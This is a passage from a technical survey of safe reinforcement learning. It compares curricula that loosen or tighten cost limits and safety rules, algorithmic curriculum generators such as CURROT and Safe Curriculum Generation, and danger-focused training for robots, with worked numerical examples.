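*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reduced human control further on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. People controlled the robot arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL, and the average success rate after training was 89.67%, compared with HIL-SERL's 83.67%. A scheduler learns when to let the arm's own policy act and when to hand over to one of two automatic helpers. It also regularly gives the policy a period without help. Several good periods in a row make the next one longer, while straying too far or a safety failure makes it shorter, so the periods form a curriculum that can become easier as well as harder. On a task with a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Lin and colleagues did not test the scheduler without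 these periods, so the periods' separate effect is unknown.

The 0.77% figure counts only the time a person controlled the arm, about 28 seconds per hour of training. It excludes time spent watching, and a person still has to be ready to take over if the arm enters an unsafe state. The arm also received some form of assistance on 56% of steps, nearly all of it automatic. One source of assistance was a program structured around the stages of each task. When the researchers removed this program on two tasks, the arm learned neither.

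Much of the labour saved had little to do with safety. *UniIntervene* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the system, concludes that the main burden in supervising real robots is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. Helping a stuck robot is easier to automate than recognising a rare disaster, because robots get stuck often enough to provide plenty of examples. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that total oversight can grow even as takeovers decline, if people spend more time on demonstrations, labels and audits. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the corrections were automatic, but people still labelled successes and failures to provide the rewards.

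## Safety rules and cost limits that change by stage

A designer can also keep the task and the protections the same and change only the constraint, which is the rule or cost limit the agent has to respect. If the constraint starts strict and loosens, the robot in the room with wet patches might begin with a limit of 1 per episode and work up to the final limit of 5. It then has the most reason to avoid the patches when it is least skilled. The constraint can instead start loose and tighten. The robot might begin with a limit of 13, drive through patches on its way to the dock, and learn to avoid them as the limit comes down to 5.

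Researchers call both loosening and tightening the limits curricula, but only loosening is meant to make training itself safer. Tightening allows more harm early on to get a better final policy, which makes sense in a simulator or wherever else early harm matters little.

In both cases, the limit only changes what the learning algorithm penalises. It does not stop the agent, as an intervention would, so an agent that has not yet learned to stay within the limit will exceed it.

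### One agent under three limits

Suppose the final limit is 5 and training lasts 500 episodes, divided into five blocks of 100. Whatever the limit is in a given block, the agent's expected cost exceeds it by 8 in the first block, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and nothing after that. Regret is measured against the final limit, even while another limit is in force.

| Limit | Limit in each block | Expected cost per episode | Excess over 5 | Regret |
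|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9, 6, 5, 4, 5 | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 500 |
| Fixed | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 13, 9, 7, 5, 5 | 8, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 1,400 |
| Falling | 13, 11, 9, 7, 5 | 21, 15, 11, 7, 5 | 16, 10, 6, 2, 0 | 3,400 |

All three agents end at a cost of 5. If regret were measured against the limit in force at the time, each agent would score 1,400, and the falling limit would look as safe as the rising one. To compare tasks with different limits, Tomilin and colleagues divide the average excess during training by the limit, which gives 0.2, 0.56 and 1.36 for the three agents.

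The example assumes that the agent learns equally fast under every limit. If limits below 3 instead kept the robot from moving, its cost would be zero for two blocks, and it would begin to learn in the third, with costs of 11, 8 and 7. Its regret would be 1,100, and it would still be over the limit when training ended. The example also leaves out reward, which is the reason for using a falling limit.

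### Rules written as small machines

People can loosen written rules as well as numerical limits. In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) compare their method to parents who let a child take more risks as it grows up. A person writes each rule as a finite-state machine, called a safeguard. It has a starting state and a table that gives the next state for everything the agent might encounter. Some states are acceptable, and others are violations from which the machine cannot return to an acceptable state.

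One of their test tasks is a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, with lava and a hostile creature called a creeper. In one rule, the agent may cross lava once it has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. Slightly simplified, the machine looks like this:

| Current state | Wood | Workbench | Lava | Creeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no wood | B | A | Violation | Violation |
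| B: has wood | B | C | Violation | Violation |
| C: has taken wood to the workbench | C | C | C | Violation |

An agent that encounters wood, the workbench and then lava moves the machine from A to B to C, where it stays. An agent that goes from the wood straight to the lava causes a violation. The same lava square is dangerous only for the second agent, so position alone is not enough to judge safety. The learning algorithm therefore adds the machine's state to what the agent observes. The agent receives its normal reward after each step, or a penalty if the machine has reached a violation. The safeguard does not block any actions, so an untrained agent can still walk into the lava.

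Omi and colleagues used five machines. The first two ban lava and creepers. The third keeps both bans after the agent has picked up wood, and the fourth is the one in the table. The fifth also lets the agent deal with a creeper once it has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table, where it could make a sword. The early rules are cruder than the later ones and forbid some harmless contact, so loosening them doesn't mean tolerating more harm.

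When the agent first reaches a new machine state, it needs some estimate of how good each action is. The algorithm averages the estimates from the k machine states that came before, with older ones counting for less:

Q(s, q, a) = (1/k) Σ Γⁱ⁻¹ Q(s, qᵢ, a), for i = 1 to k

where s is the agent's position, q is the new machine state, qᵢ is the state i steps earlier and Γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose stepping into lava has a value of −10 in both A and B, with k = 2 and Γ = 0.9. On reaching C, the agent starts with a value of (−10 − 9)/2 = −9.5, so it keeps avoiding lava until experience corrects the estimate. This errs on the side of safety, but it delays the discovery that the lava is now passable.

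Omi and colleagues also prove that any penalty smaller than the normal reward makes the best policy as safe as possible. The proof assumes that every safe step earns the same reward and that a run with a violation earns the penalty at every step. If a shortcut over lava led to a much larger reward, a small penalty would not deter the agent. In their second experiment, larger penalties reduced violations during training.

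The grid-world experiment compared the five-stage progression with three alternatives: ordinary reinforcement learning, a method that penalises states shortly before a danger, and training with only the final machine. Over ten runs, the progression earned about as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. It also caused fewer violations during training than the final machine alone, while the other two methods caused orders of magnitude more. Agents trained with only the final machine also earned less reward, because they did not explore the most rewarding parts of the map.

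The second experiment used the video game Doom, and the agent saw only the screen. The agent needed a shield before touching lava, and both a shield and a weapon before opening a door to an enemy. The progression again matched the reward of ordinary training and had the fewest violations among the four methods.

The third experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether Python code that opens a network connection was safe. The model earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 10 for each wrong one. Under the first rule, any port and address were safe. The second rule required port 8080, and the third also prohibited addresses that accept connections from anywhere. The model learned when it trained on the rules in stages, but earned no meaningful reward when it trained on the third rule alone. Unlike the rules in the games, these became stricter, so some answers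 that were correct in the first stage were wrong later. Wrong answers during training also harmed nobody. The experiment is therefore evidence that stages help a model learn a complicated rule, but not that they make training safer.

### A cost limit that rises

Simmer, a method from Sootla and colleagues, changes the cost limit in stages. In their main tests, the limit rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, one every 200 epochs. They had noticed that agents under lower limits usually had smaller bursts of cost early in training. They suspect that an agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, so it makes sense to keep the limit low during that time.

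Simmer also includes the amount left of the episode's cost limit in the agent's observations. Suppose two routes to the goal cross inside a hazard. A robot that has used 2 of its 10 points can leave by the longer exit, but one that has used 8 must take the shorter exit. Without observing its remaining budget, the robot cannot tell these situations apart. This probably helps with transfer too, because an agent that starts with 15 points and uses 5 has 10 left, a situation it has already practised.

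Sootla and colleagues compared Simmer on six Safety Gym tasks with the controller by Stooke and colleagues under a fixed cost limit of 25. Simmer reduced the cost rate (the average cost per step over all of training) by 22% to 30%. Its final returns were lower on four tasks and higher on two, mostly by small margins. The largest drop, from 27.5 to 24.0, was on a task in which a car drives to goals.

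Much of the reduction follows directly from the schedule. On the first task, the cost rates correspond to 17.7 per 1,000-step episode with Simmer and 25.1 without it. The four limits in the schedule average 17.5, so both agents' average costs were roughly what their limits allowed. The cost rate does not show how far regret against the final limit fell. The schedule was also not the only difference between the agents, because only the Simmer agents could observe their remaining budget. In a simpler test, where an agent had to swing a pendulum upright, adding that observation alone removed almost all violations of the average limit.

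Sootla and colleagues also built two versions that adjust the limit during training. One is a controller that follows a schedule written in advance but departs from it when costs are too high. The other learns by trial and error whether to raise, hold or lower the limit. Unlike the adaptive curriculum by Toonen and Simão, both can go back to an earlier stage. On a stricter version of the pendulum task that required every run to stay within the limit, both reduced the number of runs that broke it. The controller did better, but people had to supply its schedule.

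Every case still began with a burst of violations. Sootla and colleagues see no way to prevent this without further assumptions about the environment. One such assumption is that a safe policy is available from the start. Under that assumption, an algorithm from 2021 can learn without any violations, according to *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024).

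Simmer also takes longer to train, because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies. The first limit must be loose enough for the agent to do the task at all. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that lowering the limit for the algorithm CPO made failures rarer but the agent more cautious, and that at a limit of 0.01 the agent learned to stay still.

The effect of a strict cost limit on performance varies between algorithms. In *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, CPO played less accurately under limits of 4.32 and 14.4 than under 43.2 and 144. CUP played least accurately under the loosest limit. Both algorithms still exceeded the strictest limit after 5 million steps, so a very low first limit may provide less protection than expected.

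Loosening safety rules or cost limits too early is also risky. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method in which a learner gradually takes over from an existing policy. Relying on the learner too soon made the final policy worse.

### A cost limit that falls

In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) observe that some training is much safer than the real job. Their example is a rescue worker who can survive three minutes in freezing water but can practise for fifteen in warmer water. They model training and deployment as two CMDPs that differ only in their cost limits. The agent is judged only on its performance under the deployment limit.

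Their method, the cost-limit curriculum (CLiC), moves from the first limit to the second during training. If p is the fraction of training completed, the current limit is

limit = final limit + w(p) × (starting limit − final limit)

where the weight w(p) falls from 1 to 0. Three of the schedules fix this weight in advance. For the rescue worker, they give the following limits in minutes:

| Schedule | w(p) | Limit halfway through | Average limit |
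|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − p | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Cosine | cos(πp/2) | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Exponential | (e⁻ᵖ − e⁻¹)/(1 − e⁻¹) | 7.5 | 8.0 |

The cosine schedule stays loose for longest, and the exponential one tightens fastest at the start.

The fourth schedule is adaptive. It compares the agent's average reward and cost over a recent window of episodes with those in the window before. If neither has changed by more than 10%, the program treats the agent as having settled on a policy. If that policy is within the current limit, the program lowers the limit to slightly below the agent's actual cost. If the policy breaks the limit, the program adds random noise to the agent's actions so that it tries something else.

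Two small grid worlds show when relaxing the limit helps. In the first, the agent had to cross a river at least five squares wide without entering more than five river squares. Agents trained under this limit from the start learned to stay where they were, while agents trained with any of the three preset schedules found the direct crossing. In the second, the limit was one river square, and a dry path led around the water. Agents trained with the preset schedules learned to go through the river and kept doing so. Agents trained under the limit from the start found the dry path, as did those trained with the adaptive schedule.

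Shperberg and colleagues tested CLiC on three difficult Safety Gym tasks with a simulated car. Agents trained for 10 million steps, the last 5% of them under the final limit. The table gives the range of improvement in return across the three tasks, compared with training under the final limit throughout:

| Schedule | PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% |
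| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Adaptive | 40–900% | 15–80% |

Gains as large as 900% suggest that some directly trained agents had earned very little. The final policies trained with the Lagrangian penalty respected the limit, but those trained with CPO often broke it, as they also do without a curriculum. CPO's higher returns therefore did not come from safe policies.

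All the schedules raised cost during training. Among the preset schedules, the exponential one added the least and the cosine one the most, which matches the order of their average limits. For the linear schedule with CPO, Shperberg and colleagues prove that the total cost over B episodes is at most B × (starting limit + final limit)/2, plus an allowance for the algorithm's errors. For 1,000 practice rescues, this bound is 9,000 minutes in the water plus the allowance, compared with 3,000 plus a similar allowance if the final limit applies throughout. A designer who knows how much total harm is acceptable can use the bound to choose the starting limit.

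Shperberg and colleagues believed theirs was the first curriculum based on cost limits, although Sootla and colleagues had published their rising limits two years earlier. Other researchers had also relaxed constraints early in training. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) describes letting the agent explore first and restricting it gradually. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) starts with a looser limit because a strict one can keep the agent from finding any good runs to imitate.

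*Safety Modulation* (2025), which lowers the cost limit linearly from a multiple of its final value, gives another reason to start with a loose limit. The network that predicts future cost is inaccurate early in training, so under a strict limit the agent may lose reward because of bad predictions rather than bad behaviour.

### Why gradual tightening can speed up learning

A strict cost limit can stop an agent from learning at all. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) illustrates this with a simple model in which an agent walks down a branching tree, turning left or right at each of H levels. The agent receives a reward only if it completes the task and the total cost of that run stays within the limit. The tree has 2ᴴ endpoints, with costs that rise from left to right, and only the leftmost is within the final limit.

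An agent that turns at random reaches the leftmost endpoint with probability (½)ᴴ. Under the final limit it learns nothing until this happens, which takes 2ᴴ attempts on average. With a curriculum, the first limit admits the whole left half of the tree. Half of all random runs now earn a reward, and all of them began with a left turn, so the agent soon learns to turn left at the top. The next limit admits only the leftmost quarter, which teaches the second turn, and so on down the tree. Stage t needs about

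ln(2/δ) / (2ε²(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹)

attempts, where δ is the permitted chance of error in that stage and ε is how often the agent may still turn the wrong way. If ε is 2/(H + 1), the total grows roughly with H³ instead of 2ᴴ.

With 12 levels and δ = 0.05, the curriculum needs about 2,750 attempts, compared with 4,096 under the final limit. With 20 levels, it needs about 12,400, compared with more than a million. However, the resulting 20-level policy turns left with a probability of 90.5% at each level, so it reaches the correct endpoint only about 13.5% of the time.

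In the tree model, starting with a loose limit and tightening it also causes fewer violations of the final limit than starting with the strict one, even though the purpose of tightening is to speed up learning. Every run has to end somewhere, and almost every random run ends over the final limit. An agent that starts under the strict limit therefore exceeds it about a million times before its first success, while the tightening curriculum takes only 12,400 runs altogether. A strict limit makes early training safer only if the agent can learn from it or can stay within it by doing nothing, as the agents at the wide river did.

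Tzannetos and colleagues choose a limit using the agent's recent runs, so the method requires no extra ones. They take the lowest limit, no stricter than the final one, under which at least half of those runs would have earned a reward. If ten successful runs have costs of 0, 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20, the limit is 6. This method outperformed training under the final limit on a 12-level tree and on two grid worlds where the final limit allowed no contact with lava. Changing the one-half threshold made little difference.

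They then applied the method to language models solving school mathematics problems, from collections called SVAMP and GSM8K. The cost was the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the answer. A model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and used no more than 10% to 35% of the tokens it had originally needed. The table gives the share of test answers that met both conditions:

| Problems and model | Adaptive tightening | Exponential schedule | Final limit throughout |
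|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74% | 55% | 59% |
| SVAMP, MetaMath-Llemma-7B | 63% | 48% | 0% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| GSM8K, MetaMath-Llemma-7B | 53% | 10% | 0% |

The exponential schedule, which Tzannetos and colleagues took from CLiC, did well on the tree and the grid worlds but was unreliable here, where each problem had its own limit. In the first row, the average answer shrank from about 140 tokens to 3. Accuracy was 74%, compared with 77% before training and 91% after training without a limit. Long answers waste time but don't hurt anyone, so these experiments tested how well a model can learn to meet a strict limit, not how much harm it does while learning.

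### Both directions in one experiment

Sootla and colleagues compared rising limits with a fixed one, and Shperberg and colleagues did the same for falling limits. *Spend Smart, Learn Fast* (Rayan, de los Santos Verrijp and colleagues, 2025), a student project at Eindhoven University of Technology, tested both rising and falling limits with the same algorithm. The algorithm learns a single policy for many limits and is usually trained with a limit picked at random for each episode.

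In a driving simulation, an exponentially rising limit gave the highest return (5.49), random limits gave 5.24, and an exponentially falling limit gave the lowest (4.82). In a dialogue task, a linearly rising limit increased the return from 39.6 to 44.8, but the finished policy exceeded 56% of the limits the students tested it on, compared with 6% after training with random limits or a linearly falling limit. The students measured only finished policies, so their results don't show which direction causes less harm during training.

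## Curricula generated by algorithm under a safety constraint

Toonen and Simão designed their seven practice tasks by hand, and a new robot or room would need a new set. An algorithm that generates the tasks saves this work. It can also draw on far more tasks than a person could write, and fit them to each agent's progress throughout training.

The drawback is that nobody checks each task before the agent tries it. A person designing a practice room would see that the dock is in the middle of a wet patch. An algorithm takes the patch into account only if cost is part of the problem it solves, and according to Koprulu and colleagues, most curriculum methods overlook safety. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes two common ways of choosing tasks. One favours tasks with a large gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, and the other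 favours tasks that the agent can solve some of the time but has not mastered. (Researchers call this gap regret too, but it is unrelated to constraint violation regret.) Both methods choose tasks based only on how well the agent performs.

### Contexts

Before an algorithm can generate tasks, people have to decide which features of the task it may adjust. Each combination of settings is called a context. For the robot, a context could be the dock's position and the tolerance, which is how close the robot has to get. A nearby dock with a tolerance of two metres makes an easy task, and a distant one with a tolerance of ten centimetres makes a hard one.

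Each context defines a CMDP, and these may differ in starting position, transition function, reward and cost. The agent observes the context, so a single policy can cover all contexts. A curriculum is a sequence of probability distributions over contexts. The first distribution might place the dock within a metre of the robot. The last is the target distribution, which might place the dock anywhere along the far wall with the smallest tolerance.

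### CURROT

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning via Constrained Optimal Transport* (Klink, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CURROT, a method that moves the practice contexts as close to the target as the agent's current ability allows. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which can be pictured as how far one would have to carry the earth in one pile to form another. If the practice docks are 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor and the target docks are at 7, 8 and 9 metres, each dock has to move 6 metres, so the distance is 6.

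After each round of training, CURROT chooses the next distribution p by solving this problem:

minimise W(p, μ)

subject to R(x) ≥ ζ for every context x that p can produce

and W(p, p₊) ≤ ε

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, μ is the target distribution and R(x) is the agent's expected return in context x. The threshold ζ is the return that counts as success, and p₊ is a distribution built from contexts in which the agent has succeeded. CURROT estimates R(x) from past episodes, giving the most weight to those in similar contexts. These estimates are poor for contexts unlike any the agent has tried, so ε limits how far the curriculum can move in one step.

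An earlier method applied the threshold only to the average return, so a curriculum could pass without containing any tasks of intermediate difficulty. For example, if the agent always earns 1 on the easiest tasks and 0 on the hardest, an equal mix of the two meets a threshold of 0.5. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the earlier method did produce such mixtures. CURROT avoids them by applying the threshold to every context.

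In one test, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. The contexts set the positions of the objects and the agent, and whether the door was open, which gave 81,920 possible tasks. The curriculum began with the agent standing in front of the box. All 20 training runs with the curriculum produced a good policy, while agents that trained on the target tasks from the start succeeded in only some runs.

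### How CURROT places goals in hazards

Koprulu and colleagues created safety-maze by adding hazards to one of CURROT's test mazes. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the target goals are in a corridor along the top. A hazardous area lies between them, but the agent can avoid it by going along the bottom and up the right side. The cost limit is zero, so the agent has to take this detour.

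CURROT first placed goals along the bottom, then moved them directly towards the top, which put most of them inside the hazardous area early in training. These goals met CURROT's criteria for good practice because they were closer to the target and the agent could reach them. But when a goal was inside the hazard, the agent had to either enter and incur cost or stay out and fail the task.

The problem arose even though the agent's learning algorithm penalised cost, so a safe learning algorithm does not solve it by itself. The curriculum rewards progress through the hazard while the learning algorithm discourages it, a conflict that Koprulu and colleagues call a misalignment of objectives.

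A different measure of distance might have routed the goals around the hazard. Klink and colleagues tested CURROT in a grid where a long wall separated the agent from the target goals. Agents got no return on the target goals when CURROT used straight-line distance, but averaged 0.62 when it used the length of the shortest walkable path. A designer could treat hazards as walls in the same way, but would have to know where they all were.

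### Safe Curriculum Generation

Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), the method proposed by Koprulu and colleagues, adds a cost constraint to CURROT's problem:

minimise W(p, μ)

subject to R(x) ≥ ζ and C(x) ≤ dₓ for every context x that p can produce

and W(p, p₊) ≤ ε

where C(x) is the agent's expected cost in context x and dₓ is the highest cost at which SCG will still use a context. Suppose ζ is 0.6, dₓ is 1, and the robot could practise with any of four docks:

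| Dock | Distance from target | Expected return | Expected cost | CURROT | SCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the robot | 8 m | 0.95 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Past the patches, by the wall | 5 m | 0.7 | 0.5 | Allowed | Chosen |
| In the middle of a wet patch | 4 m | 0.9 | 3 | Chosen | Excluded |
| At the target | 0 m | 0.2 | 2 | Excluded | Excluded |

Both methods choose the allowed dock closest to the target, but only SCG rules out the one in the wet patch.

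The threshold dₓ is separate from the cost limit d, which applies to the average cost over the target contexts. In the experiments, d was zero, while dₓ was 0.25 in the maze and 1 elsewhere. SCG can therefore select a context in which the agent is predicted to exceed d, and each such episode can add as much as dₓ to the constraint violation regret. Setting dₓ to zero would probably leave an agent early in training with almost no contexts to practise in.

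An untrained agent may not have a single context in which it is both safe and successful, so SCG starts by searching for some. Training has three phases:

1. **Low cost first.** SCG keeps a memory of contexts that went well. In this phase, a context enters the memory if its cost in the latest episode was no higher than the median cost of those already there. If the memory holds costs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, the median is 2, so a context with a cost of 1.5 gets in. If it replaces the one with a cost of 8, the median falls to 1.5 and the standard becomes stricter. SCG builds p₊ by spreading a cloud of similar contexts around those in the memory, with more weight on the cheaper ones. The phase ends when the median cost falls to dₓ.
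2. **High reward next.** A context now enters the memory if its return was at least as high as the median return. SCG gradually shifts the weight from low cost to high reward, and the phase ends when the median return reaches ζ.
3. **Approach to the target.** A context now has to meet both thresholds. As in CURROT, the memory keeps the successful contexts that are closest to the target, and the curriculum moves towards the target for the rest of training.

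In the maze, SCG first chose goals with a high tolerance. Some were inside the hazardous area, but the agent could succeed without entering it. The goals then moved up the right-hand side as their tolerance shrank.

Unlike the teacher in CISR, SCG never intervenes during an episode. It can identify a context as dangerous only after the agent incurs a cost there or in a similar context.

### Tests against other curricula

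The main experiments used three simulated domains. In each of them, the context set the position and tolerance of the goal:

| Domain | Task | Runs per method | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-maze | Move to a goal around a hazardous area | 10 | 2 million |
| Safety-goal | Drive a car to a goal using simulated laser readings | 5 | 1.5 million |
| Safety-push | Push a box to a goal, with hazards in the middle and a dead end that can trap the agent | 5 | 3 million |

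The experiments compared SCG with five published methods and three baselines. The published methods were CURROT; SPDL, which applies its threshold to average return; GoalGAN, which generates goals of intermediate difficulty; ALP-GMM, which favours tasks on which the agent's performance is changing fastest; and PLR, which replays tasks whose outcomes the agent predicted badly. One baseline trained on the target contexts from the start. The other two were simple attempts to make CURROT safe, either by replacing its reward constraint with a cost constraint or by subtracting cost from reward. All the agents learned with PPOLag.

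The published methods GoalGAN, ALP-GMM and PLR did badly in these tests, but they were at a disadvantage because they assume that every context matters equally, whereas the target goals occupied a narrow strip. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the value of a cost constraint. The comparisons with CURROT, its two modified versions and direct training are more informative.

SCG was the only method that combined zero final cost with the highest success rate in all three domains. CURROT's final policies also had zero cost and succeeded every time in the maze, but they had lower success rates than SCG's in the other two domains. When Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG's policies on individual goals with the smallest tolerance, the policies failed only at some goals just above the hazards in safety-goal.

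The results for safety during training are less one-sided. They cover the practice tasks as well as the target, and since the cost limit is zero, every bit of expected cost counts as regret. The paper shows them only as plots:

- **Safety-maze:** SCG had much less regret than CURROT, but direct training had the least of all. The two modified versions of CURROT had about as much as SCG or less. All three of these methods failed to learn the task in some runs.
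- **Safety-goal:** Both modified versions of CURROT finished with regret as low as SCG's, but they learned the task less reliably.
- **Safety-push:** SCG had the least regret and the highest success rate.

Koprulu and colleagues suspect that direct training made agents too cautious in the maze. Since an agent that does nothing has no regret, they compared regret only among methods that had learned the task well. Among these, SCG was the safest in every domain, but in safety-goal and safety-push it was the only method that had learned the task well. The experiments therefore support only the narrower conclusion that SCG learned the task reliably without the high regret that CURROT produced. With only five runs per method in two of the domains, small differences could be due to chance.

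In safety-push, the researchers also trained agents directly on the target with three other safe learning algorithms, CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS. These too had high regret and failed in several runs, so the problems with direct training were not limited to PPOLag. In a fourth domain, safety-passage, SCG again had the highest success rate and the lowest costs.

Koprulu and colleagues also calculated how much regret the agents would have accumulated if they had faced the target contexts throughout training. In the maze, this regret took longest to level off under SCG, because the curriculum holds the agent back until it behaves safely. A designer who needs a safe agent on the target task soon would have to weigh that delay against the harm avoided during training.

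### What each part of SCG contributes

To find out which parts of SCG matter, the researchers removed them one at a time in safety-push. Without the low-cost phase, median regret rose only slightly, but several runs ended with unsafe policies. Without the high-reward phase, regret did not rise and learning was a little slower. Removing both phases and beginning with the approach to the target led to the highest regret and slowest learning of all the versions, and the final success rate dropped.

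That last version still had the cost constraint, so the constraint alone was not enough. It also needs contexts the agent can already handle, which either of the first two phases can find. Putting safety first mainly made the final policies more dependable.

The results also depended on the settings. With dₓ at 0.5 instead of 1, regret was sometimes lower, but it varied more between runs and several final policies were unsafe. Speeding up or slowing down the shift between low cost and high reward reduced the success rate. The researchers chose several other settings by trying different values.

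SCG does not guarantee a limit on total regret. It also depends on the starting distribution. If the first contexts are dangerous, the algorithm may need several rounds to find safer ones, and the agent incurs costs in the meantime. Koprulu and colleagues suggest combining SCG with a learning algorithm that has its own safety guarantee.

### What people still supply

Although an algorithm generates the tasks, people make most of the decisions that determine whether the curriculum can be safe:

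| Decision | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Which settings the algorithm may adjust | If it can move the dock but not the wet patches, there may be no safe route to practise |
| How to measure the distance between contexts | Two tasks may look similar although a hazard or a wall separates them |
| What counts as cost | The algorithm ignores any danger that people left out |
| The thresholds for return and cost | Strict thresholds stall the curriculum, and loose ones admit dangerous tasks |
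| The starting distribution | The agent may incur costs before the algorithm finds a safe context |

The distance measure is easy to overlook because straight-line distance is the obvious choice when contexts are positions. *Tracking Control for a Spherical Pendulum via Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which applies CURROT to a robot, calls the measure a "crucial ingredient" and tests an alternative. For the key-and-door puzzle, Klink and colleagues designed a measure by hand that accounted for whether the door was locked.

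These decisions require different knowledge from writing the practice tasks. The designer no longer has to choose the order of the rooms, but has to specify how similar any two rooms are. If the hazards are obvious and a few tasks are enough, writing them by hand may well be easier.

### Seeking out danger in a simulator

If the agent trains only in a simulator, an algorithm can instead send it where accidents are most likely. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) did this with four-legged robots in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*. A neural network learned to predict future safety cost, which included leaning too far and hitting obstacles with the thigh or shank. The curriculum then gave the robots more practice with the terrains and random disturbances that had the worst predicted outcomes. It did not change the reward or the learning algorithm.

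The researchers trained three policies with each of three curricula and had each policy cross a raised step 100 times on real robots. The robots hit the step with a shank in 10.7% of crossings after the new curriculum, compared with 25.7% after the standard one and 29.0% after one that favoured tasks on which performance was improving. On a staircase, the robot had shank collisions in 33 of 50 trials with the standard policy and none with the new one.

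Foot scrapes did not improve in the same way. On the raised step there were 29.0 per 100 crossings, about as many as with the standard curriculum (31.0) and twice as many as with the third one (14.3). The cost function did not include foot contact, and Ovinnikov and colleagues think the training may have shifted contact from the shank to the foot. SCG would have the same problem if people left a hazard out of its cost function.

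SCG is designed to reduce harm while the agent learns, whereas this method allows more simulated accidents to reduce real ones later. If used to train a real machine, this method would favour practising on the most dangerous ground.

### Scenario generation with probably approximately safe guarantees

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) also focus training on dangerous situations, but they aim to bound how often the trained policy breaks a safety rule. "Approximately" means that the policy may break the rule with some small probability. "Probably" means that the bounds could be wrong because the test runs happened to be unrepresentative.

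Their method works as follows:

1. An agent learns a policy with ordinary PPO.
2. The researchers collect 1,000 runs of this policy and label each one safe or unsafe. A whole run gets the label, so the rule can cover things like average speed that no single state reveals.
3. An algorithm fits two barrier certificates, functions that mark out a region of states from which the policy should stay safe. One is strict and grows outwards from the starting states. The other is lenient and shrinks inwards. Each has a violation rate attached to it, and these serve as the lower and upper bounds for the policy.
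4. States inside the lenient region but outside the strict one are "tentatively unsafe". The agent goes through a second round of training that concentrates on them.
5. The researchers calculate the bounds again for the new policy.

To find more states of this kind, they use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image of the task into a short list of numbers and can turn such lists back into images. States with similar lists tend to look alike, so the algorithm can search near the ones it has already found. For the second round, an expert can set the simulator to start episodes in these states. Without an expert, the algorithm picks the ordinary starting states from which earlier runs reached them.

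The guarantee depends on three assumptions: every starting state is safe, the strict region lies inside the lenient one, and the sampled runs are representative of what the policy will encounter in use. The third is the hardest to satisfy, because a robot trained on dry floors may later work on wet ones.

They tested the method on Ant, the four-legged walker, and on CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Both rounds of training lasted 100,000 episodes. The table gives the bounds on the violation rate at 99.9% confidence, with some of the alternatives they tried for the second round:

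| Second round of training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Tentatively unsafe states | 9–18% | 10–15% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| CoDE, which generates training environments | 8–29% | 15–29% |
| More ordinary PPO | 20–45% | 21–43% |

The new method had the lowest upper bound on both tasks, and its reward was within two percentage points of the best alternative's. On CartPole, the new upper bound of 15% is below the old lower bound of 21%, so the policy itself must have become safer. Narrower bounds alone could mean only that the researchers knew more about the same policy. On Ant, the old and new ranges overlap, but the new one lies entirely below the range for more ordinary training.

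An upper bound of 15% to 18% still allows a violation in about one run in six, which is far too many if a violation means falling down a stairwell. The bounds also apply only to a finished policy, so they do not limit the harm an agent does while it is still learning. *SPoRt* (2025) explains that this kind of guarantee traditionally requires independent samples from one fixed distribution, whereas a learning agent's behaviour keeps changing. Each update to the policy therefore requires new test runs.

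## Learned models of what is dangerous

Safe Curriculum Generation learns about danger only from costs the agent has already incurred. To block a harmful action before the agent tries it, a program has to predict where that action leads. It can do this with a safety abstraction, a simplified model that keeps only the facts that matter for danger. For example, whether the robot skids depends on its position, its speed and the wet patches, but not on where the dock is, so the model can leave out the dock.

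### An exact definition

Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, define an abstraction as a function φ that sorts the states of a CMDP into groups. It preserves safety if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group meet two conditions for every action a and every group g:

C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a)

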